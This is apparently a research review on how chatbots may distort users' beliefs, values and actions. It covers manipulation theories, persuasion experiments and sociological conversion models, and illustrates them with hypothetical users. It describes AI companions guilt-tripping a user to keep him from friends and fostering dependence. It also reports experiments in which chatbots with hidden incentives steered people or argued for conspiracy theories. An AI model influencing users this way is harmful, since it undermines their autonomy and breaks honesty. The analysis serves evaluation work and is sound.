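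A small language model discarded conversations that looked irrelevant, such as requests to fix code, and kept 110,233 of the 1,499,397 conversations. A larger model rated the potential for distortion in each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. Where it found moderate or severe potential, it also checked for evidence that the distortion had occurred.

To validate the ratings, a person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales. The larger model gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Coming within one level is easy, because a rater who answered "mild" every time would do so for everything except "severe". In a separate check on 5,000 conversations, the small model discarded about 12% of those with any moderate or severe score in the full ratings.

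The table gives the main results as shares of all the conversations. The last column matters for interpreting them.

| What the AI may distort | Severe potential | Distortion that occurred | Did the rule require regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.076% | 0.048% | No |
| Actions | 0.01–0.1% | 0.018% | Yes, or seeing that the action wasn't really one's own |
| Values | 0.01–0.1% | None found | Yes, or discomfort or disavowal |

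The percentages for actual distortion correspond to roughly 720 conversations in which beliefs were distorted and 270 in which actions were. Risk was concentrated in personal topics. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% for software development. In conversations with such potential, actual distortion was more common among people who treated the AI as an authority or were attached to it. Dev and Ben resemble these two groups.

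### Why finding no distorted values is weak evidence

The rule for values required both that the user had taken on a value or moral stance from the conversation and that they had later expressed regret, discomfort or disavowal because of the AI's influence. If the evidence was unclear, the model was to answer "unknown".

Sharma and colleagues also listed signs to help the model decide. Signs of distortion included saying "I guess you're right" and later disowning the view, feeling "talked into" a position, and resenting having left a moral judgment to the AI. Signs of legitimate development included pushing back before reaching a view, feeling clarity or relief, and connecting the new view to deeper commitments. The model was also told to look for ownership, such as someone saying "I've decided" rather than "you convinced me".

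These are reasonable signs, and Ana shows most of the good ones, but a satisfied convert can show several too. Ben might well say that he has decided human friendship is shallow and that it's a relief to admit it. The wording is also unreliable in the other direction, since an honest person says "you convinced me" after losing a fair argument. Someone who never regrets the change can't meet the second part of the rule, so the method could not have counted the most complete conversions.

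The results for beliefs suggest how much this matters. The model could check whether a user's new belief was false, and a plain statement of conviction was enough for a case to count. Most of the people identified this way still believed what the AI had told them, so a rule that required regret would have missed most of these cases. Sharma and colleagues had no similar way to check a value, which is presumably why they relied on regret.

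Examining one transcript at a time is a limitation here too, because someone whose values changed in March and who had doubts in June would probably voice those doubts in a different conversation, to a friend, or to nobody. Sharma and colleagues refined the rules for beliefs and actions using a handful of real examples, but they could find none for values, so nobody knows whether the model can detect a case.

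The method may miss most cases, so finding none in 1.5 million conversations doesn't establish how rare they are. If it caught every case, the true rate would almost certainly be below about two in a million. But suppose one in ten affected people comes to regret the change, one in twenty of those says so in the same conversation, and the models detect one in five of these. The method would then catch one case in a thousand, and finding none would be compatible with a true rate of 0.2%, or about 3,000 conversations, which is four times the rate for beliefs. The fractions are guesses, but Sharma and colleagues also warn that their null result isn't evidence that no distortion occurred.

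### What users approve of

Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings measure approval more directly. Sharma and colleagues collected ratings from more than 500,000 conversations between October 2024 and November 2025, and about 80% of the ratings were positive. Risky conversations received higher ratings, whether the risk was to beliefs, values or actions.

Conversations in which people had actually adopted false beliefs also got ratings above the baseline. Those with actual distortion of actions or values got ratings well below it, unsurprisingly, since the rules for both looked for regret. The models evidently flagged some value cases in this sample, though they had found none in the December one. One would expect this pattern if people rate a conversation lower when they notice a problem and are otherwise pleased with it.

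The ratings are limited evidence. They cover whole conversations, nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply, and people who leave ratings may differ from those who don't. Still, if people had noticed these risks and disliked them, the ratings should have been lower.

Sharma and colleagues then tested whether this preference carries over into training. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited the chatbot to take over a user's judgment, and generated 32 answers to each. A reward model, trained with the aim of favouring helpful, honest and harmless answers, then picked the best. Its choices didn't change the share of disempowering answers much. So at least one company's reward model didn't reproduce the bias in users' ratings, but it offered little protection either.

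### What regret can still show

Regret is more useful when it concerns the process. Some of the people in the December sample sent partners or relatives messages Claude wrote, and immediately felt that "it wasn't me". Their regret is good evidence because they identified what the AI had contributed and what they would have done without it. The regret also came quickly, since an angry reply can arrive within minutes. A change in what someone values may take years to cause trouble, and by then the person may no longer connect the trouble with the AI.

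Regret about the result is much weaker evidence. Ana may wish at every family dinner that she had never started the argument about meat, but she would still have reasoned her way to the change. Parfit's would-be poet would regret a life he had chosen knowingly. Someone might also be glad of a change that began with deception. For example, a man who was lied to about a charity's work might come to love volunteering there.

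People can also come to regret things under new influences. If Ben moves in with a sister who hates chatbots, he may regret ever having used one. If he deletes the app and feels miserable for a week, he may regret leaving it, which shows that he was attached but not that leaving was a mistake. People who join or leave a group tend to retell their past to suit their present views, so an evaluator should look for details they can check against the transcripts.

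Companies could still learn a lot by asking former users, whose regrets are missing from records of current conversations. They would need to contact people who gradually stopped using the AI as well as those who complained. A rise in regret after an update would be a good reason to investigate, but a fall would be harder to interpret, because a version better at making users content would lower regret whether or not it treated them fairly.

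It would also help to ask people beforehand what they want. Alice's request to refuse her unhealthy food is a record of what she wanted before the assistant influenced her. It shouldn't bind her forever, since she may have good reasons to change her mind. But when a person's later approval contradicts their earlier instructions, an evaluator knows which change to explain and can look for the conversations in which it happened.

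### Dev's happiness

Dev easily passes the approval test. He also wouldn't meet Sharma and colleagues' criterion for actual distortion of values, because he has no regret. But he might well count as severe on their measure of potential distortion, since its signs include handing over moral judgments across three or more major areas of life. The two results are compatible because he has given an AI the opportunity to replace his judgment with its own, but nothing he has said shows whether it did.

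Dev's earlier ratings wouldn't settle this, because on many of the questions he had no view until the adviser supplied one. The adviser may have persuaded him with good arguments or may only have been the first to offer a view, and Dev would be equally content either way.

His approval would mean more if it had survived a test. He could take some of his new views to a friend who disagrees, or ask a different AI to make the opposing case, and then spend a few weeks without the adviser. If he still held the views and could explain why, we would have good reason to regard them as his own. If he dropped them at the first objection, his approval would have meant very little. For now, it shows only that he likes his new views, which doesn't settle whether the adviser wronged him.

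## Rational persuasion and manipulation by chatbots

Whether Dev's adviser wronged him depends on how it got him to adopt its views, not on how much he changed or whether his new views are sensible and he likes them. He has a complaint if it manipulated him, but not if it persuaded him rationally.

Rational persuasion changes someone's mind by offering relevant considerations in a form the person can examine, answer and reject. It works because the person comes to see those considerations as reasons. Ana's assistant did this when it gave her the arguments against eating meat and then, at her request, the best case on the other side. Rational persuasion can involve emotion, since people can learn something about suffering from slaughterhouse footage that they can't learn from figures. It can also lead to a false conclusion if the best available evidence is misleading.

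True statements aren't enough for rational persuasion, though. Suppose the assistant had mentioned only facts that favoured vegetarianism and let Ana think she was getting a fair survey. She would have weighed its arguments without knowing that it had left out the ones on the other side. Most people would call that manipulation, meaning influence that works by something other than giving the person good reasons. Philosophers disagree about how it works.

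### Four accounts and their counterexamples

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2018) defines manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. By this definition, a shopping site manipulates a customer if it works out when she is tired and saves its worst offers for those moments. People can't guard against what they can't see, which helps explain why discovering manipulation feels so different from losing an argument. But plenty of manipulation is done openly. When a mother sighs that she'll just spend Christmas alone, she expects her son to notice what she is doing, and he does notice but still cancels his trip.

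Robert Noggle's account starts from the idea that beliefs, desires and emotions can go right or wrong. Beliefs should fit the evidence, for example, and fear should fit the danger. A manipulator tries to make another person's attitudes go wrong, by the manipulator's own standards. Iago does this when he makes Othello jealous of a faithful wife, and so does a mother who makes her son feel guilty when she knows he has nothing to feel guilty about. The account has trouble with cases where the manipulated person makes no mistake. A friend who says she will never speak to you again unless you lend her money, and means it, has manipulated you, even though your belief that you'll lose her if you refuse is true and your dismay is fitting.

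Cases like hers suggest that manipulation is a kind of pressure that falls short of coercion, such as nagging, sulking or emotional blackmail. The target could refuse, but the manipulator has made refusing unpleasant for reasons unrelated to the merits of the request. This account fits the friend and the mother well, but not Iago, who puts no pressure on Othello and even warns him against jealousy.

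Michael Klenk's account covers all three. He argues that manipulators try to get someone to do, think or feel something without caring whether their method shows that person the reasons for it. Iago would tell the truth if it worked better than planting a handkerchief, and the mother would shout instead of sighing if that got results. But people often influence each other innocently without thinking about reasons. Someone who puts on cheerful music for a friend after a bad day doesn't care whether the song gives the friend a reason to be cheerful. Klenk's account seems to imply that this is manipulation too, unless he can explain why it isn't.

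### When nobody clearly intends anything

All of this concerns people, who have aims, and it is unclear whether a chatbot has aims in the same sense. The company that trained it, a second company that built a product on it, and the user may all have shaped what it writes. Published rules can show what the developer intended. Anthropic treats its constitution, a long document about how Claude should behave, as the final authority on the subject, and argues in *Claude's new constitution* that publishing it lets people tell intended behaviour from unintended. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI commits itself to optimising for users' benefit rather than for revenue or time on the site. Outsiders can compare the product with statements like these, but they don't help much with Chloe, whose chatbot did something that nobody intended.

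Noggle's account is the hardest to apply to a chatbot, because it depends on what the influencer regards as a mistake. Evaluators could use their own standards instead, which would work for factual beliefs. For values, though, they would have to decide which conclusions are correct, and whether they judged Ana to have been manipulated would then depend on their own views about eating meat.

Hiddenness is easier to apply, because an evaluator can judge it by what the user didn't know, whatever the system intended. Chloe didn't know that her chatbot was following her lead. But users know almost nothing about how a chatbot produces its replies, so the evaluator would have to count only the facts that, if known, would have changed the user's response.

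The pressure account doesn't require a theory of machine minds. Each time Ben spent an evening with friends, his companion replied as if wounded, and the transcript shows this whether or not the companion felt anything. But by this account, nothing was wrong in Dev's case, because his adviser never penalized him for disagreeing.

Klenk's account can apply to chatbots if we ask whether training favoured a kind of reply because it helps people see reasons or only because it gets a result, instead of asking whether the chatbot cares. The European Union's ban on some manipulative AI avoids the problem of intent in a related way, by covering effects as well as aims. Companies usually train for accuracy as well as approval, so indifference to reasons will be a matter of degree.

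Evaluators could test whether reasons determine a chatbot's arguments by keeping the moral problem the same and changing something irrelevant to it, such as the user's starting opinion or the product that the operator sells. If the chatbot then switches sides, reasons weren't determining its arguments. Ana's assistant would pass, because it changed sides only when she asked it to. But a chatbot trained to defend one party's line would pass too, so evaluators would also need to vary the evidence and check that its arguments change accordingly.

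### The disclosure test

Anthropic's *Claude's constitution*, published in January 2026, treats it as a warning sign of manipulation if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, or that it expects the person to be upset to learn about. Applying this test doesn't require choosing between philosophical theories. The test also allows harmless concealment, such as a tutor withholding an answer so that a student can find it, since the tutor would happily explain this afterwards and the student would seldom mind.

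In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promised not to let its models be used for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. The company rewrote the document a year later, and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the new text as based on a small set of values. One is honesty and transparency, which, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. This amounts to a duty of disclosure, since a model that is truthful about what it does can't deny that it is steering someone. Another is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

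Openly admitted influence shows why the second value is needed. Suppose Ben's companion tells him it is trying to make him feel guilty about going out, because it hates the evenings without him. Ben is touched rather than upset to learn this, so the disclosure test doesn't flag the influence. Yet the guilt still keeps him at home, and it has no bearing on whether he should see his friends.

There is some evidence that admissions and warnings don't prevent influence. Teng and colleagues, who ran the experiment on moral judgments in Hong Kong, cite a study in which biased AI writing assistants shifted people's attitudes to social issues even when the researchers had warned them about the bias. So a company could comply with a disclosure rule by adding a line to its welcome screen, without much reducing its chatbot's influence on users.

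Anthropic's constitution also requires that appeals to emotion be accurate and relevant, and the companion's guilt trip fails at least the relevance requirement. It also fails OpenAI's agency value. But "strengthening people's ability to choose" leaves a lot to judgment, so it needs worked examples for difficult cases such as admitted pressure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases.

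The test has another weakness as evidence, because a chatbot's report of what it would be comfortable disclosing may not match what it does. Evaluators could instead tell users exactly how a system had influenced them, then see whether they objected and whether they kept the new view. This would be close to an experimental version of Christman's test of whether a person would disown a value after learning how they came by it.

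### How far people moved

Evaluators could detect manipulation by measuring how much people change if it changed them more than honest argument does, but for a while the best-known result suggested otherwise. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked about 2,200 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. A chatbot then answered that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. This was encouraging for rational persuasion, since many psychologists had thought such believers largely immune to evidence.

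Later experiments tested whether chatbots could also persuade people of falsehoods. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had GPT-4o argue for or against it. The chatbot increased belief about as effectively as it reduced it. Danry and colleagues (2025) found that deceptive explanations from a language model changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. An evaluator therefore can't tell from the size of a belief change whether the person has been informed or misled.

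When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues instructed the chatbot to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. That is a reason to check the accuracy of what a chatbot tells people, though fact-checking does less to protect their values than their factual beliefs.

Another experiment varied the chatbot's hidden purpose. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,035 people in the United States and Britain. Each chose an everyday problem about money, work, health, privacy or relationships and discussed it with GPT-4o for 5 to 10 turns. They rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. In four of the six groups, the researchers gave the chatbot a secret incentive. Some incentives were harmful, such as making a lonely user more dependent on the chatbot or steering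 someone towards a preferred worldview. The matching prosocial incentives were to encourage support from other people and to present several perspectives. In half of the groups, the chatbot had a profile of the user, including their values and personality.

| Chatbot's secret incentive | Average shift, no profile | Average shift, with profile |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9.7 | 10.4 |
| Prosocial | −2.8 | −0.4 |
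| None | 3.5 | −0.5 |

A positive number in the first two rows means people moved in the direction of the incentive. Harmful incentives moved people by about 10 points, while prosocial ones had no reliable effect. Having a profile made no significant difference, which is surprising given the worry about personalised persuasion. But the profile came from a questionnaire, and eight months of conversation give a companion chatbot far more information about someone.

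Shen and colleagues also report that the four groups with secret incentives shifted by 5.8 points on average, against 1.4 in the two without, a small effect. This comparison is less secure because, if the groups were about the same size, the averages in the table imply an overall shift nearer 4 points. The difference from the controls would then be borderline. The gap between harmful and prosocial incentives is large enough to hold either way.

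Shen and colleagues explain the larger shifts under harmful incentives by where people started, and they are probably right. The harmful incentives pushed people towards views they initially resisted, so they had a long way to move, while many people already agreed with the views that the prosocial incentives favoured. Someone who already thinks that friends matter can't shift much further towards that view. If this explanation is right, a large shift isn't in itself a sign of bad influence, since a chatbot that argued a lonely person out of a harmful view they really held might produce a shift as large as any in the table.

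Some safety tests nevertheless rely on the size of the change in opinion. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) treats a significant change as a sign of successful "persuasion and manipulation", without separating the two. It places most of the models tested in a yellow zone for this risk, meaning that developers should strengthen safeguards and control how the models are used. This is a reasonable measure of how much a model could do if misused, but as a measure of manipulation it would count the chatbot that talked people out of conspiracy theories as a danger.

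### How long the change lasted

The main evidence about moral judgments, an experiment by Teng and colleagues, seems to count against using durability to tell reasoned value change from manipulation. One might expect a view to last longer when a person has reasons for it than when they were merely talked into it, but the changes in this experiment were still there two weeks after a five-minute conversation with a chatbot that concealed its purpose.

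The researchers had told the persuading chatbot to act as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position" and never to say which way it was pushing. To make someone more lenient, it was told to raise points such as the wrongdoer's motives, the pressure they were under and whether the harm could be undone. To make someone stricter, it was told to bring up foreseeable harm and neglected duties. Pushing people to be stricter produced the bigger change. Among the 26 people in that analysis, average ratings rose from 3.2 on the nine-point scale to 4.4 after the chat and 4.7 at the follow-up.

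These numbers are less reliable than they look. The sample was small, and most participants were students or recent graduates in one city. The neutral chatbot talked about subjects such as cats and dogs, so nobody spent five minutes discussing an act of nepotism with a chatbot that wasn't trying to persuade them. Some of the change could therefore have come from thinking about the case for longer.

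The bigger problem is that the first rating determined the direction of the push, which was always towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway. The main index of persuasion makes this worse because it counts the same drift as success in one condition and failure in the other. A fall from 8 to 7 is a gain of 0.125 after a chat with the persuading chatbot, but a loss of 0.125 after a chat with the neutral one. Assigning the direction at random would have avoided this and also shown whether a chatbot can push people further towards an extreme.

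Teng and colleagues checked for drift by comparing scenarios with similar starting points. Immediately after the chats, only the ratings in the persuasion condition had moved, which is good evidence that the conversations had an effect. Over the next two weeks, however, the high ratings in the control condition also fell. The check compares how the two sets changed over those weeks, not how far apart they were at the end. Some of the lasting effect may therefore be drift that would have happened anyway. The researchers also describe the effect as growing stronger with time, but the ratings did not differ significantly between the end of the chat and the follow-up.

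A more recent experiment found a change that soon disappeared. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, gave 200 American adults three real dilemmas in turn. Participants wrote advice for the person in each dilemma and completed a standard questionnaire on how much various values matter to them. For the second dilemma, most participants could talk it over with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the others read a fixed list of considerations written with the same three models' help. The chatbots had instructions to support the person's thinking without recommending anything or promoting any value.

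Even so, people who talked with a chatbot shifted towards personal values, such as achievement, relative to social ones, such as loyalty and care for others. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points compared with people who read the list. By the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference had almost disappeared.

Judging by these results, durability is a poor guide to how a change came about. The effect of honestly debunking conspiracy theories lasted two months, and the effect of secretly pushing moral judgments apparently lasted two weeks. The effect of a conversation with no persuasive aim was gone by the next task. People also forget good arguments, while some remember a humiliation for life. If value change means lasting change, durability does show whether it happened, and by that measure Rahman and colleagues found a temporary change of emphasis.

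A temporary effect can still matter to someone who talks with an AI every day. Suppose each conversation shifts a value by $s$ points, and a fraction $k$ of the accumulated shift survives until the next conversation. After many conversations, the total approaches

$$s + sk + sk^2 + \dots = \frac{s}{1-k}$$

If $s$ is 0.4 and nothing survives, the total never exceeds 0.4. If half survives, it approaches 0.8, and if nine-tenths survives, it approaches 4. These values of $k$ are invented, because no experiment has measured it over months. The results of Rahman and colleagues suggest that $k$ may be close to zero for their kind of conversation. Even so, the full 0.4 would affect a person like Dev each time he asked for advice, which he did for every decision. His values might look unchanged on a questionnaire he filled in on a day when he had not asked for any.

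### What people noticed

Teng and colleagues conclude that their participants were unaware of the influence. They didn't ask about this directly, but inferred it from the similar ratings the two chatbots got for being likable and convincing. But someone can notice that a chatbot is pushing them and still like it, as Ben might, and it is unclear what "convincing" means for a chat about cats. The ratings suggest that nothing struck people as odd. To find out what participants had noticed, the researchers could have asked them to guess which way the chatbot was pushing them.

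In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, people's opinions of a chatbot didn't predict whether their values shifted. Nobody was trying to manipulate them, so unawareness on its own can't be a sign of manipulation. In ordinary life, for example, few people could say which of their teachers made them value precision, or when. Awareness isn't a sign of fair treatment either, as the mother's sigh and the admitted guilt trip show.

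More importantly, participants did not know that their own rating of an act determined which side Teng and colleagues' chatbot argued. The considerations it raised do bear on wrongdoing. A pressured manager is perhaps less to blame, and nepotism does harm people who deserved the job. But a participant who rated the same act 4 instead of 6 would have heard the opposite case from the same supposedly neutral coach, and most people would want to know that before giving its points any weight. By Klenk's standard this is plainly manipulation, and it also fails the disclosure test, since the instructions forbade disclosure. Someone reading a single transcript would see a polite and thoughtful conversation.

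Looking for manipulative tricks in a chatbot's text may not help much in detecting manipulation. Shen and colleagues describe an experiment by Sabour and colleagues (2025) in which a chatbot with a hidden harmful objective was nearly as effective without a list of psychological tactics as with one. Shen and colleagues also compared several existing methods of detecting manipulation with their own participants' changes of belief and found that none tracked the changes well.

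A manipulation detector shouldn't track belief change too closely, because manipulation often fails and good arguments often succeed. Shen and colleagues asked four language models to predict how much each person's belief would shift, given the conversation and the person's first rating. The predictions correlated with the actual shifts at about 0.4 to 0.5, and information about personality barely improved them. Evaluators could use such predictions to identify conversations likely to change someone's beliefs, but would then have to find out why.

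Measuring people's beliefs after they learn about the hidden incentive would be more informative. Shen and colleagues told every participant about it, but only after taking the last belief ratings. One more rating would have shown who kept the new belief after learning where it came from. If most people dropped it, that would be strong evidence that the hidden incentive had mattered to them. If they kept it, the result would be ambiguous, since people can go on believing something after learning that its source was unreliable.

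### The case that chatbots are still weak manipulators

Some people who have reviewed this research think that alarm about manipulative AI is premature. Claims about irresistible persuasion have a poor record. In 1957 the market researcher James Vicary claimed that messages flashed too briefly to notice had increased Coca-Cola sales in a cinema, but he later admitted making the result up. Well-studied sales techniques have real but modest effects. For example, getting someone to agree to a small request first accounts for only about 2 or 3% of the variation in whether people agree to a larger one. Repetition helps for a while and then starts to annoy people. On this view, a hostile AI couldn't count on talking a particular person into something drastic, and safety researchers have more important problems to work on.

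The experiments partly support this. In the groups with secret incentives, half the participants moved no more than 2 points out of 100 in the direction of the incentive, and some of them moved the other way. Most of the studies measured opinions on a scale, and moving a slider has no consequences for the participant. Teng and colleagues found that people who had become more lenient about an act didn't significantly change how much punishment they thought it deserved, which suggests that the new judgment had little effect on their related views.

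But averages can hide large differences between people, and a company with hundreds of millions of users needn't move many of them very far to have a large effect. The evidence is also ageing, since Shen and colleagues used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and companies have since released far more capable ones. The Shanghai researchers noted in 2025 that newly released models were gradually scoring lower on safety for persuasion. And the results on conspiracy theories are hard to reconcile with the idea that people barely change their minds, at least when a chatbot can respond to the particular things they say.

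The sceptics mostly ask whether an AI could reliably make a chosen person do something extreme. A system much too weak for that could still teach a lonely man to think less of his friends. Many of the sceptics accept this, and regard dependence on a companion over months as more dangerous than any single persuasive conversation. Ben talked to his companion for eight months, and it never needed to win an argument because each conversation only had to leave him a little less inclined to ring anyone.

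## Stage models of how people convert

Sociologists of religion have studied slow changes like Ben's since the 1960s. They asked why people join small religious groups whose beliefs nearly everyone else finds strange, and found that the company people kept often mattered more than the arguments they heard. They use "conversion" to mean a change in a person's whole outlook and identity, usually with new ties and commitments. The word doesn't imply wrongdoing. Several researchers divided conversion into conditions or stages, which an evaluator could look for in a long relationship with an AI.

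### Seven conditions for joining

The best-known model comes from Lofland and Stark's *Becoming a World-Saver* (1965). They studied a tiny group on the American West Coast that followed a Korean prophet and expected God to restore the earth to the Garden of Eden by 1967. The group, whose name they disguised, was an early branch of the Unification Church. Their evidence came from about a year and a half of observation inside the group and interviews with converts, their families and people who had taken an interest without joining. By mid-1963 the group had 21 converts, and the researchers had full information on 15 of them.

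The model has seven conditions, which work like a funnel because each one reduces the number of possible converts:

1. **Tension.** The person has felt a painful gap between the life they want and the life they have, usually for years. One convert saw himself as an intellectual and inventor but had twice dropped out of college.
2. **A religious way of solving problems.** They look for answers in an unseen world rather than in psychiatry or politics. One former soldier kept moving between the group's house and a psychiatric ward because he couldn't decide which explanation of his troubles to accept.
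3. **Seeking.** Ordinary churches have disappointed them, and they are trying out alternatives.
4. **A turning point.** They meet the group just after an illness, a move, a failed exam or some other event that leaves them needing to do something new.
5. **A bond with a member.** They become attached to someone in the group, often while they still find its beliefs far-fetched.
6. **Weak outside ties.** Nobody outside the group is close enough to hold them back.
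7. **Intensive interaction.** They have daily or even hourly contact with committed members.

The first six conditions produce a verbal convert, who sincerely professes the belief but does little about it. The seventh produces a total convert, who puts their life at the group's disposal. One woman resisted for 11 months before she moved into the group's shared house, then went from lukewarm belief to total dedication within two months.

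Lofland and Stark describe the final step as "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends". The group's missionary in America, whom they call Miss Lee, recalled feeling spiritually alive among the prophet's followers and at one with his message in spirit, although she couldn't yet agree with it intellectually. The same process could work in reverse. A newly married student was close to joining, but his wife was unhappy at the meetings, so one night he tearfully gave the group up. He still thought its message was probably true and took months to stop believing it.

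### How the conditions fared in other groups

Lofland and Stark offered the model as a starting point for studying other groups. According to Breschel's *Lofland, John*, Lofland later maintained that it was only an example of how to build a model for one movement. By then, other researchers were already testing it more widely.

*The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model* (Snow and Phillips, 1980) is the most careful test of the model. Snow had spent a year and a half taking part in Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist movement whose American members chanted for happiness and world peace. He and Phillips combined his observations with 504 testimonies from the movement's newspaper and interviews with 15 core members. The percentages below come from the 330 testimonies that gave enough detail.

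| Condition | Finding in Nichiren Shoshu | Necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Tension | Members recalled about three problems each, but some had noticed none before joining | No |
| Religious way of solving problems | 22% had one | No |
| Seeking | 22% had been seekers | No |
| Turning point | 72% mentioned an event that might count | Doubtful |
| Bond with a member | Friends or relatives had recruited 82% | Yes |
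| Weak outside ties | Members kept their ties, and some ties grew stronger | No |
| Intensive interaction | An experienced member looked after each newcomer | Yes |

The result for tension is the most instructive, because nearly everyone has problems. In a 1957 survey that Snow and Phillips cite, 19% of American adults said they had at some time felt on the verge of a nervous breakdown. Some members also learned from the movement that their old lives had been miserable; one had thought himself a saint until he began chanting. Turning points raised the same difficulty, because members often used the phrase for something that happened after they joined, such as the movement's leader waving in one woman's direction at a convention.

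Outside ties survived partly because the movement taught members to blame themselves for their troubles, so they quarrelled less with parents and flatmates. It also encouraged them to see every friend as a future member. Snow and Phillips suggest that cutting ties matters more in groups that live communally or that the public regards as peculiar.

Their study also has a weakness, because its testimonies came from committed members and appeared in a newspaper that the movement used for recruiting. Without similar information about people who came to a few meetings and left, one can't tell how well a friendship in the group, or any other marker, predicts conversion. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 80% of people who convert had serious problems beforehand, and so did 75% of those who don't. Learning that someone has serious problems would then multiply the odds of conversion by only 80/75,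 or about 1.07.

Four years later, *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion?* (Greil and Rudy, 1984) compared ten case studies, including the original one. Bonds with members mattered in eight of the groups. Weak outside ties mattered in six, mostly groups that the public looked down on and that required members to give up their former roles. Greil and Rudy report intensive interaction in all ten, which overstates the evidence. Their table shows no evidence either way for the Mormons, and they counted a UFO cult because it demanded great commitment, although its members had little to do with each other.

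Greil and Rudy also complain that many researchers counted anyone who joined a group as a convert without checking whether the person's outlook had changed. Evaluators of AI could make the same mistake by treating heavy use as conversion. Greil and Rudy recommend giving up the search for a standard sequence and studying how organisations arrange people's contact with one another. They think converts learn a new outlook much as people learn any new social role.

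### Six types and seven stages

Lofland himself moved away from a single model. In *Conversion Motifs* (1981), he and Norman Skonovd distinguished six types of conversion, which differ in how much pressure other people apply and in whether belief or participation comes first.

| Type | How it typically happens | Social pressure | What comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectual | Private study, for example of books | Little or none | Belief |
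| Mystical | A sudden, overwhelming experience, like St Paul's | Little or none | Belief |
| Experimental | Trying out a practice to see if it works | Low | Participation |
| Affectional | Growing fond of people who believe | Moderate | Participation |
| Revivalist | Strong emotion in a crowd | High | Participation |
| Coercive | Sustained pressure and fear, as in a prison camp | High | Participation |

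Only the last type is coercive, and Lofland and Skonovd considered it rare. Greil and Rudy point out that several types may occur within one group. The same is probably true among users of one chatbot, so showing that one user reasoned their way to a new outlook wouldn't show that the others did.

Rambo (1989), in *Conversion*, tried to combine the different approaches into a seven-stage model. A person lives in a certain setting (context), and something disrupts their life (crisis). They look for an answer (quest), meet someone who offers one (encounter) and get to know the group (interaction). Then they make a decision, often in public (commitment), and live with the results (consequences). Rambo doesn't claim that everyone goes through the stages in this order, and expects people to move back and forth between them.

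Rambo reports an objection from Luther Gerlach and Virginia Hine that is especially relevant to AI. They argued that the encounter comes first, because the person learns of an alternative and acquires words for their dissatisfaction only through it. If they were right, an evaluator can't assume that a lonely user had complaints about friends before using the app. Ben may have thought his friendships were fine until his companion gave him words for what they lacked.

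### The active convert

Early explanations of conversion treated the convert as passive, pushed into belief by misfortune or a clever recruiter. The sociologist James T. Richardson describes the opposing view in *Conversion*, an entry in the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society. Researchers who studied the new religions of the 1960s and 1970s found that recruits usually acted of their own accord. Some compared the alternatives systematically, and they negotiated over what they would have to do and believe. Lofland came to partly share this view, and by 1978 he was urging students to examine "how people go about converting themselves".

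An evaluator could look for the same kind of activity in a transcript. Ana asks for opposing arguments and brings back objections, so she is an active convert. But a user who is active at the start may not stay active. Snow and Phillips point out that an initial interest doesn't explain how it later became a preoccupation, which they attribute to what happens between the newcomer and the group. An evaluator should therefore check whether a user is trying alternatives in the eighth month as well as in the first.

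Kilbourne and Richardson (1989), in *Paradigm Conflict, Types of Conversion, and Conversion Theories*, classify theories of conversion by whether the convert is active or passive and by whether the explanation lies within the person or between people. Chloe is an active convert, but her mission developed between her and the chatbot, so her own activity can't fully explain it.

### Four signs in how converts talk

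If joining a group doesn't prove conversion, researchers need another way to recognise it. In *The Convert as a Social Type*, Snow and Machalek (1983) reject several popular signs, including a glassy stare, and propose listening to how people talk instead. Drawing mainly on Snow's time with Nichiren Shoshu, they describe four signs in how converts talk. The lines in the table's last column are invented. The first two might come from Ben's chat log and the others from Chloe's.

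| Sign | Example from Nichiren Shoshu | Possible line in a chat log |
|---|---|---|
| A rewritten biography | A 16-year-old decided that she used to be a bum | "I thought I had fun with them. I was just scared of being alone." |
| One explanation for everything | A man came to see himself as the cause of all his troubles at work | "My sister cancelled lunch. That's humans for you." |
| Refusal of comparisons | A member was indignant when a newcomer likened the movement's recruiting to that of Hare Krishna | "Please don't call it a role-play. Nothing like this has ever happened." |
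| Embrace of the convert role | A tennis player felt that two tournaments had been for world peace | "I don't have a career any more. I have you to get out." |

Each sign is narrower than it may sound. Converts reinterpret most of their past in light of the conversion, whereas everybody revises theirs a little. Everybody has favourite explanations, but a convert has already decided on the cause before hearing what happened. Converts use comparisons, for example with a birth or an explosion, and resist only those that treat their belief as equivalent to its rivals. The convert role extends into every part of life. One member's parents found him more pleasant since he joined, but complained that he related almost everything they said to karma or chanting.

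Snow and Machalek argue that converts can be identified by how they talk, whatever they believe, and they give examples from politics as well as religion. An evaluator could therefore use the four signs without judging anyone's new values. It is less certain how well all four work. McKinnon notes that the theory has been criticized, but that later studies of other groups have mostly supported the first sign, the rewritten biography.

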